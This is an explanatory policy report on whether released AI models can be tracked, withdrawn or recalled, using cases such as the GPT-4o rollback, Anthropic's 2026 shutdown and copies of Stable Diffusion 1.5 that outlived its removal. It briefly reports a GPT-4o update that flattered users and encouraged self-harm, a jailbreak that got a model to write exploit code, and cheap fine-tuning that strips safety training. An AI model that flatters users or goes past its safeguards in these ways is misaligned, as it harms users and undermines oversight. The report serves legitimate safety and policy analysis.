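# Can AI systems be tracked and controlled after release?

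## What would it mean to control an AI system after release, and why might it be impossible?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot or an image generator is physically a file of numbers, called weights, which together hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open models, defines weights as the numbers that set how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone who has the file and a machine large enough to load it can run the model. Making the file is the expensive part. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The weights of the top openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

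Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its provider's servers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers back, but never hold a copy of the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey guided by more than 100 experts, notes that most of their developers keep the training data and code private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are only several months behind the best hosted ones, so the question of control applies to models near the frontier, not just old or weak ones.

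Control after release means the power to observe, change, restrict or stop a system that people are already using. Tracking is narrower and means knowing where the copies and products of a model are and who uses them. Recall means ending the use of copies already handed out, which is different from ending further supply. A publisher can end the supply of a book by no longer printing it, but recalling the book would mean taking back the copies readers already have.

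### What spreads

Copies of the weights spread, and so do altered versions and outputs.

Users can copy a released model exactly, or change its weights to make an altered version, called a derivative. The most common method is fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples to give it a new skill or manner. Users also compress models so that they run on cheaper machines, and merge several models into one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, follow one released model as strangers make derivatives and upload them, and other strangers alter those again. Public repositories now host millions of models, many of them descended from a fairly small number of originals. Most of this modification is harmless, and much of it is useful, such as adapting a model to a language its developer ignored. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026)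 report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Outputs are what a model produces, including text, images, computer code and, if the model is connected to other software, actions such as sending a message or running a program. Hosted models release outputs just as downloaded ones do, so a provider that never releases its weights still releases an enormous quantity of outputs every day. Another developer can train a new model on those outputs (distillation) and gain some of the first model's abilities without access to its weights.

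### What a provider can do, and what survives a download

The table compares the powers a company has over a model it hosts with those it keeps once a user has a copy on a private machine.

| Power | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identify users | The provider can require accounts and check identities | A download site can ask for an account; anyone who gets the file second-hand stays unknown |
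| Monitor use | Requests and answers pass through the provider's servers | Nothing passes through them |
| Limit use | The provider caps volume and filters requests and answers | The holder can switch filters off; only the cost of hardware limits volume |
| Patch faults | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a fix, and holders decide whether to install it |
| Suspend a user | The provider closes the account | There is no account to close, only a licence to enforce |
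| Withdraw the model | The provider switches it off | Sites can stop offering the file; existing copies go on working |

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so it could not roll that model back, whatever problems people might find. Providers can also shut down a hosted model entirely, as happened with two models in June 2026.

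A developer that releases a model's weights keeps some control, mostly through its power over supply and the model's licence. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a licence can be difficult to enforce when its terms are heavily customised. Many people also use open-weight models through a third company's servers instead of their own, and that company can identify, monitor and suspend them much as any provider would. These powers disappear completely only when someone runs a copy privately, so the share of use that is private matters a great deal to everything that follows.

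### Older forms of the worry

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The two problems are connected because harms tend to appear only as a technology scales up and becomes part of economic and social life, a process described in the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which restates the dilemma.

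Open weights make the dilemma worse. Collingridge had in mind technologies that become harder to change gradually, over years, whereas a developer who publishes weights gives up most of the powers in the table at the first download, about when wide use begins to reveal what the model does. Still, he described late control as "costly and slow", not impossible, and he proposed keeping several options open, preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

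Before open-weight language models existed, the lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that regulators would struggle with AI both before and after release. Before release, development can be discreet (it needs little visible infrastructure, unlike a nuclear plant, which is hard to hide), diffuse (contributors may live anywhere), discrete (people design the components separately, without coordinating) and opaque (outsiders cannot see how the parts work). After release, the problems are foreseeability and control, because a system that keeps learning may act in ways its designers could not have predicted.

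Scherer also distinguished the loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, from the loss of general control, when no human can. A model can be downloaded without either loss. The developer loses control of the copy, but the person who downloads it gains control, so a model may be beyond the reach of its developer and the state while still firmly under someone's control.

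He did not think regulation was hopeless. Large companies were already buying up AI firms (Google had bought the British firm DeepMind for $500 million in 2014), and if advanced AI needed great computing power, only governments and big firms could build it. That argument has held up well for training. Barnett finds that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. But although training a model is expensive and easy to see, once its weights are published, people can use it without much money and without being noticed.

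### The argument for infeasibility

The modern argument has five premises. They are not equally secure.

1. Copying a model costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Seizing one copy therefore tells an investigator nothing about how many others exist. Solaiman and colleagues list ways of passing on AI systems that run down to USB sticks and QR codes. Barnett points out that developers multiply copies themselves, because ordinary training spreads the weights over many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. Nobody has solved the problem of proving to an outsider that every copy is gone, even for a model that its developer never released.

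2. A private copy sends no signal. The computation happens on the holder's own machine, which need not be online. This premise is weaker for the largest models. To run Llama 3.1 405B, one of the two best open-weight models of early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues calculated that a user needed at least eight high-end chips costing about $200,000, and a seller of such equipment could keep records. But a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer, and nobody keeps a register of those.

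3. Holders can alter their copies until marks and safeguards are gone. Marks here means hidden signals that identify a model or its outputs; safeguards means the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed safety training for a few hundred dollars or less. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so that defenders can only hope to make the work onerous. That is a claim about price. If removing a safeguard cost as much as training a new model, the premise would lose most of its force.

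4. Harmful use looks like ordinary use. A security engineer and a burglar of networks both want a model to find the flaw in a program, and Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an example of abilities that are closely intertwined. An inspector who could watch a copy at work would often still have to guess at the purpose. This premise troubles hosted models too, though their providers can at least look at an account's history.

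5. Holders outnumber any inspectorate. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository. Downloads are a poor count of holders, since one laboratory may fetch the same file many times over. Yet even if only one download in a hundred reached somebody new, 30,000 holders would join every month, for one model.

An example shows how the first and last premises combine. Suppose that 10,000 people hold a model, a government orders them all to delete it, and each independently complies with a probability of 99.9 per cent, which is far higher than the compliance rate for most laws. On average, about ten copies survive, and the chance that none does is 0.999^10,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000. Anyone who kept a copy can then make more for free. The order has still removed about 99.9 per cent of the copies, and whether that counts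 as a failure depends on what the model can do. It would be a great success if the model makes spam, but ten remaining copies might be too many if the model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that released AI "cannot be controlled" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that copies cannot be recalled. It follows from little more than the first premise and one holder who won't give up a copy, and hardly anyone in the field disputes it. The International AI Safety Report finds no way to roll back published weights wholesale, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access as one of five traits that set open-weight models apart. Even people with a commercial interest in openness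 agree. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the research group Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models, treats release as irreversible, whereas a closed model can still be opened later. Removing a model from the main download sites is still useful because it puts up "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users", according to the International AI Safety Report, even though determined ones will find the file elsewhere.

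A bolder claim is that copies cannot be located. This claim depends on the second premise and, unlike complete recall, is a matter of degree, because an observer may see most of a model's descendants and miss the rest. Casper and colleagues say only that tracking "can be difficult", and they describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone. These methods need access to the weights, so they work on published derivatives but not on a file on a private disk. Barnett allows that if a developer had shared weights with only a limited group, authorities might be able to stop them spreading further, though verifying that nobody had made another copy would remain extremely difficult. Researchers would have to measure what share of all copies and derivatives is visible, and that share may differ between a model that needs a rack of chips and one that runs on a laptop.

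The strongest claim is that harm cannot be attributed. This could mean that nobody can tell which model produced a fake video or a piece of malicious code, who was using it, or which of the people who altered the model should answer for the result. Tse and colleagues say that developers who release weights lose the ability to trace misuse to its source. Toh and Jain add that attribution gets weaker each time someone alters a derivative and uploads it again, and the International AI Safety Report says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model for harm. These are good reasons to expect attribution to fail often, but they don't show that it must always fail. A single successful attribution would disprove that claim, whereas the claim that a released model cannot be recalled is true if even one copy survives. Attribution also doesn't depend on tracking. Detectives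 who seize a fraudster's laptop may find the model and its output there without having known that this copy existed.

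## Can a released model be withdrawn?

Companies and governments have tried to withdraw released models several times since 2023. Providers could shut down hosted models within hours or days. Once a model's weights were out, the developer could remove some of the download sources, but it could not stop people from using copies they already had. Most of these developers made only a small effort, so their failures need careful interpretation. Of the four that withdrew something after weights had spread, only Meta seems to have pursued copies posted by other people.

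### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent the company a directive under export controls (the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

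Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the department had not ordered a general shutdown. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that both models were unavailable within hours, and that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

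The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and turned to export controls when it refused. Anthropic considered the findings minor. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

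The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), after 19 days offline.

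So a state can stop a hosted model within hours by writing to one company, even if that company publicly disagrees and says it has deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also covered Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where Anthropic had to turn it back on afterwards. A provider can withdraw a model from other companies' servers as long as it still controls the service that runs on them.

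However, the government wanted to exclude only some users, and Anthropic could obey only by excluding everyone. The company could cut off any customer, but it didn't know enough about its customers to tell which ones the order covered. Two weeks later, after it had time to draw up a list, it was able to serve Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. A provider that checked passports at sign-up could probably have followed the original order as written, although it would have lost customers and had to store many sensitive documents.

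The shutdown also left alone everything the models had already produced. Three days of answers, including any code or vulnerability reports, stayed on customers' machines. Anthropic had required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, so it could look back for signs of misuse, but finding a dangerous answer in a log does not take it away from the person who received it. (Whether such an answer counts as an export is a separate legal question.)

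The shutdown also may not have removed the ability that had alarmed the government. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, the ability remained available from several other suppliers after the government withdrew the product.

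Finally, the case was easy in one important respect, because the weights had never left servers that Anthropic controlled. If someone had stolen them between 9 and 12 June, the stolen copy would have kept working through all 19 days.

### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI repaired GPT-4o in April 2025 by replacing a faulty update with the previous version, and users had a working model throughout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company began the update on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday its staff could see that the new version was flattering people, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24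 hours because they wanted to avoid breaking anything else.

OpenAI fully removed the bad version four days after fully releasing it. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. None of them had to install anything or agree to the change.

OpenAI's tests before launch had looked good, and so had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. As in Collingridge's dilemma, the harm appeared only once the model was widely used, but OpenAI could still control the model easily because every conversation passed through its servers. The company could not retrieve bad advice that users had already read, and some users may have acted on it.

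### Four withdrawals after the weights had spread

**LLaMA.** From 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its first large language model, only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Other people soon put the model on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face.

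Meta filed takedown requests, including a notice to GitHub dated 20 March (Meta, 2023). The notice named a single repository and said that most or all of its forks (copies made by other users) also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub then applied it to the entire network of 403 repositories. This was an efficient way to stop supply, but it came 17 days after the leak and had no effect on the torrents. In a letter that June, two US senators described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" and asked what Meta had done to track its distribution and end use (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

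CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quotes Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution as saying that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. Takedowns can make this worse, because the people who comply with them are mostly not the malicious actors. Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models itself, so no one found out what years of determined enforcement would have achieved.

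**WizardLM-2.** Microsoft's withdrawal in 2024 was much faster than Meta's but still too late. On 15 April its WizardLM research team announced three models in *Introducing WizardLM-2!* and shared the weights of two, then deleted the weights a few hours later. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, the team explained that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for abusive or other harmful text that Microsoft required before release.

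By then several people had downloaded the files and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported. The larger model has 141 billion parameters, or about 280 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, but the copy that the user alpindale put on Hugging Face, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, dates from 16 April, the day after the announcement. It was still up in July 2026, when its page showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month.

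Microsoft did hold back the third model, a 70-billion-parameter version due in the following days. It had not yet shared those weights, so nobody else had a copy to restore. The cloud company OctoAI kept serving the larger model after the withdrawal and had the firm Vijil test it for toxicity. The model scored 98.33, compared with 89.46 for the base model it was built on (higher is better). The failed withdrawal therefore probably did little harm, but only by luck, because the copies would have been just as permanent if the model had scored badly.

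**Stable Diffusion 1.5.** The company Runway released this image generator in October 2022, and there was good evidence that it caused harm. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found that its training data contained child sexual abuse images. Stanford researchers and the child-safety organisation Thorn had already reported that offenders were using the model to make more. *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024), an essay by two AI safety experts, reports that the model was downloaded from Hugging Face over 6 million times in the month before its removal.

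Runway took down its page for the model on 29 August 2024, days after one of the essay's writers asked why the model was still public. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining and did not present the removal as a safety measure. The essay's writers found the model still on Civitai, another download site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) found no sign of a similar removal on Civitai or GitHub.

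Copies also returned to Hugging Face, the site Runway had left. A community group's page there, *SD v1.5*, hosted the model by 7 September, nine days after the removal. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file that it describes as hash-identical to Runway's original, meaning that a short code computed from each file is the same. Another mirror, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August 2026.

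The community page showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November, according to Hugging Face. Because the figure fell, it must cover a recent period, presumably a month, rather than being a running total. If these figures are comparable with the earlier 6 million, this one mirror had reached more than 60 per cent of the original's downloads within eight months. The later fall could easily reflect people moving to newer models.

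None of this measures abuse, and downloads are a poor proxy for it. Thorn wrote in November 2024 that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular tools for making such material in dark-web communities devoted to it. Offenders in these communities are highly motivated and often technically skilled, so removing one download page probably didn't stop many of them. Thorn still wanted hosts to remove the model. It also called for figures on how common the material is before and after such measures, which are needed to judge whether removal helps.

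In 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, but never took down the weights. The removal is sometimes mistaken for a withdrawal of the model itself. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented criminal allegations against her, and Google said on 31 October that it would remove the model from the site "to prevent confusion". VentureBeat noted that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's API, the interface by which programs send requests to a hosted model.

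In a letter of 21 November, published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Senator Blackburn wrote that developers had already put Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure is more likely to be a count of downloads. She called on Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them.

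Google could withdraw Gemma 3 only from its own servers. It appears to have eventually done so, perhaps just to make way for a successor. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemma 3 API not working*, users reported errors from Gemma 3 while Gemma 4 still worked, and they were sorry to lose the older model. The withdrawal would not have affected developers running their own copies.

### Why the supply continued

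Recall failed in all four cases because private copies don't depend on the developer (see the first section). The failure to stop supply needs a different explanation, since GitHub removed 403 repositories in response to one notice.

Licensing is part of the explanation. Meta had given LLaMA only to approved researchers, so it could claim that everyone else's copy infringed its rights. Microsoft released WizardLM-2 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone copy and redistribute the work and cannot be revoked at will. Stable Diffusion's licence is similar on this point, although it forbids certain uses. Commenters quoted its "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" grant in julien-c's *Legal issue(s)*, a 2022 Hugging Face thread about an attempt to remove Runway's release of the model. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power,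 asked Hugging Face to take the release down as a leak of its intellectual property, then reversed its request. A developer that has granted such a licence can delete its own page, but it has little basis in copyright for making others delete their copies.

A host can remove a file under its own rules, without a copyright claim. When Thorn reported what appeared to be a copy of Stable Diffusion's training dataset, Hugging Face reviewed it and disabled access under its rules, but left mirrors of the model up. According to an IEEE Spectrum essay, Civitai said it would remove the model only on evidence of misuse. Exact copies are easy to recognise by their hashes, so a few large sites acting together could have made Stable Diffusion 1.5 considerably harder to find. As far as the public record shows, they never tried. These cases are strong evidence that published weights cannot be recalled,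 but they show little about how much a serious effort could reduce their availability.

### gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3

WizardLM-2, which Microsoft released by mistake, was public for a few hours. OpenAI meant gpt-oss-120b to spread, and it has spread much further than WizardLM-2 could have in that time. Casper and colleagues include pulling and replacing hazardous models among the ways to manage open-weight risk, but doing this with a model so widely held would only reduce the number of new users.

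Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and could still have withheld the weights until it released them on 27 July. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures placed the model within one generation of the American frontier. The US government was soon considering responses, including trade restrictions on Moonshot, sanctions, and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. These measures all act on suppliers or hosts, so none would disable a copy that someone had already saved. Sharma doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

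American lawmakers have nonetheless ordered one recall of open weights, from machines the government owns. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. An organisation can do this because it knows what computers it has and can discipline staff who keep a copy. Sharma's comparison with telecoms equipment shows that recall is slow even for large physical objects. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished six years later. Deleting a model costs almost nothing by comparison, but it is harder to find out who has a copy than to locate a radio mast, which stays in place.

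Sharma adds that users of open weights depend on the supplier for the next, better version. If the supplier stopped releasing new versions, existing copies would still run but would become outdated, which could matter a great deal to a country trying to keep up with the frontier. It matters much less when an old model is good enough to cause the harm in question, as with the 2022 image generator that offenders still use.

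### The European recall power

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it may accept binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk instead. Under the timetable in the 2024 text, the power applies from 2 August 2026, six days after Kimi K3's weights were released.

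The Act distinguishes withdrawal from recall, which people conflate when they talk about withdrawing a model. It defines both terms for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure "aiming to achieve the return to the provider" of a system already supplied, or to take it out of service or disable it. The word "aiming" suggests that a provider could satisfy a recall order by making a proper attempt, even if many copies survived.

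An order under Article 93 against a hosted model could work much as the American directive did in June 2026, and would perhaps be easier to apply. The Commission is responsible for a territory, and a provider can estimate customers' locations from billing details and network addresses far more easily than it can establish their nationality, though some users would disguise their location.

If a model's weights have been published, the provider could delete its own page, ask other sites to remove their copies, end its commercial hosting agreements and warn known customers. It could not disable copies on other people's computers, and the Commission could not normally use Article 93 against those people, because the article applies to providers. People who modify a model rarely count as providers of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that they do when they use more than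 about a third of the computing power that went into the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

Under other parts of the Act, national authorities can act against AI systems that present a risk, so they could order a European company to stop offering a chatbot built on a recalled model. But the Act places no duties on individuals who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. If the recall power had existed in August 2024 and the Commission had used it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Runway would have begun by deleting the page it deleted anyway. Any further effect would have depended on whether Hugging Face, Civitai and the makers of hundreds of derivatives cooperated.

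## How far do published models spread, and how much of it can anyone see?

Published models spread very widely, and researchers can see much of what happens in public. They can count the versions that people upload, trace many of them back to the models they were derived from, and find some of the machines that run them. Nobody has measured how many more copies are on private disks, so the share of all copies that an observer could locate is unknown.

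### What a download count measures

Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public model repositories in summer 2026, up from 2.43 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). A repository is a page holding one model's files, and several repositories may hold the same weights. Only 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads, while 85.6 per cent of the models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. An observer could therefore follow nearly all downloads by watching about 44,000 repositories. But this would be a poor way to look for dangerous models, because a model downloaded only 50 times may still have determined users.

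A model's downloads can far outnumber the people who use it. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is more than 100 for each of the 13 million users that Hugging Face (2026) reports. Most of these downloads must come from programs that fetch the file repeatedly.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for repeated downloads using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Old models still looked implausibly popular because outdated software kept loading them without any meaningful use. For many analyses, the researchers therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

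That filter works for studying trends, but it dates a model by when its page was created. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, came second to DeepSeek-R1 in the researchers' ranking of models created in the year to August 2025. The entry is evidently a copy that someone uploaded after Runway deleted the original. The logs also left out any model that was no longer public when the researchers collected their data, so they lack the download histories of deleted pages, which makes withdrawals harder to study.

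Even Hugging Face can misread the download logs. Its spring 2026 report states that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues had earlier given the same percentage for 2,875 models, those that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. Hugging Face's report probably misstates that result and so overstates how concentrated demand is.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading language models by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. It treats any request for a model's files as a download and leaves out image generators and the small search models that dominate the site's traffic, so its total measures something different from the 2.2 billion of Longpre and colleagues. The report also gives a total of over 3 billion for the same models and period, perhaps because Lambert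 and Brand removed unusual spikes from only one of the two figures.

Lambert and Brand also point out that download counts can miss some use. A company can download a model once and run it on thousands of servers, cloud services keep their own stored copies, and people get models from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Download counts can therefore overstate how many people use a model while understating how many machines run it. The researchers found that the available measures of usage agree on the broad trends, so download counts are good evidence that open models are spreading fast, but they are not a reliable measure of how many people have a particular model.

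Companies also have reasons to choose flattering numbers. In August 2026, Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for its Qwen models (Fortune, 2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* found that this was about a third more than the count on Hugging Face, the platform Alibaba cited.

### Family trees

People who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected these records for 1.86 million models and linked each derivative to its parent to form family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models over five generations. IBM's original had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. Some other trees span nearly 40 generations.

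When uploaders name the parent, anyone can list a model's descendants, see when each appeared and read its terms of use. Laufer and colleagues did this for the entire site with public data.

This way of tracing model families depends on uploaders being honest and careful. If someone alters a model and doesn't name the original, the new model looks like the first of its family. About a third of the models have no model card, the page that describes a model and how it was built, and cards are missing far more often from models with no recorded relatives. Some of those models are original, but others may be unlabelled derivatives, which researchers can sometimes recognise from their weights. A derivative that its maker never uploads doesn't appear in the data.

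Licence terms also get lost as models are adapted, even in families that are easy to see. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative, mostly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Google's licence for Gemma bans sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When derivatives of Gemma change licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither rule. Many of these changes may breach the original terms, and a developer seeking to enforce its licence could find them in the same public records.

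The size of a model family depends heavily on what counts as a member. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. By summer its figure was 151,448, and people had been adding about 180 to 210 a day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba put the total above 300,000.

Lambert and Brand used a narrower definition. They excluded derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and copies that people had merely compressed to run on their own machines. These exclusions make sense for measuring which models developers build on, but compressed copies matter a great deal to anyone who wants to remove a model. The AI Wire reported that the Qwen team had published only 54 of the 28,531 copies of Qwen models in one popular compressed format. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly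 repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Many users therefore get their copy from an intermediary's page, which the original developer does not control.

### Models with their safeguards removed

Repackaging matters most when a host or a government might want to remove the model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveys models whose makers deliberately removed the training to refuse harmful requests. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest such a model, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026, used GPT-5 to sort them, and discarded 30 per cent as irrelevant.

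They were left with 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed redistributions, plus a smaller number of merged models and harmful datasets. On average, other accounts and makers had repackaged each original 2.4 times. But one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 repackaged copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's originals averaged fewer than two.

Deleting the source page doesn't remove the model, because redistributors download the original, compress it and upload the result as new files under another account. These copies don't depend on the original page, so they keep working after it disappears. With an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original, deleting the original removes less than a third of a model's known repositories. The compressed copies left behind are also easier to use than the original, because they are the ones that run on ordinary computers. Some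 originals may have no copies, and deleting those would end the known public supply.

After the researchers finished collecting data, one of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say what fraction of the 936 remains available, so readers can't judge how much the removal achieved.

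An independent study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that copies also spread between sites. The researchers started with 1,218 models they knew had no safeguards and used links between related models to find others whose descriptions were incomplete. They identified 11,598, nearly three quarters of which were compressed copies. A third of the models had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms, so removing them all from Hugging Face would still have left thousands available.

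The two totals are not directly comparable. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, while 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they found and confirmed that all 84 would produce harmful content, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many models they missed. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by GPT-5 with no human check, and it didn't measure false alarms or missed models. Its keyword search would probably miss a model with an innocent name and a blank description. It didn't search private repositories or other download sites, and it counted repositories, not distinct sets of weights.

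#### A target for enforcement

At least 1,055 accounts produced original models, and 61 per cent of them produced just one. A host that targeted producers would therefore have to pursue a large and changing group. Redistribution, which 10a Labs calls "the ecosystem's narrowest point", is much more concentrated. Three accounts are responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and they may represent only two operations, since one describes itself as part of the team behind the largest of the three.

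If a host removed all three accounts, about 4,200 of the 8,164 compressed copies would disappear. Availability would probably fall by less than half, because other accounts may hold copies of the same models. About a thousand other redistributors were also active, and some could take over, since the largest accounts do much of the work automatically. Models without safeguards make up 80 per cent of the largest redistributor's output but only 6 per cent of the output of another, which has published more than 26,000 models. A host would want to remove individual files from that second account rather than the whole account.

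Even temporary disruption could help, because software developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install. 10a Labs found that new applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began before a surge in the supply of new models and coincided with the spread of a service that lets people install a compressed model with one command. If easier access caused the growth, making access harder should reduce casual use, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

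#### How much of the use is malicious?

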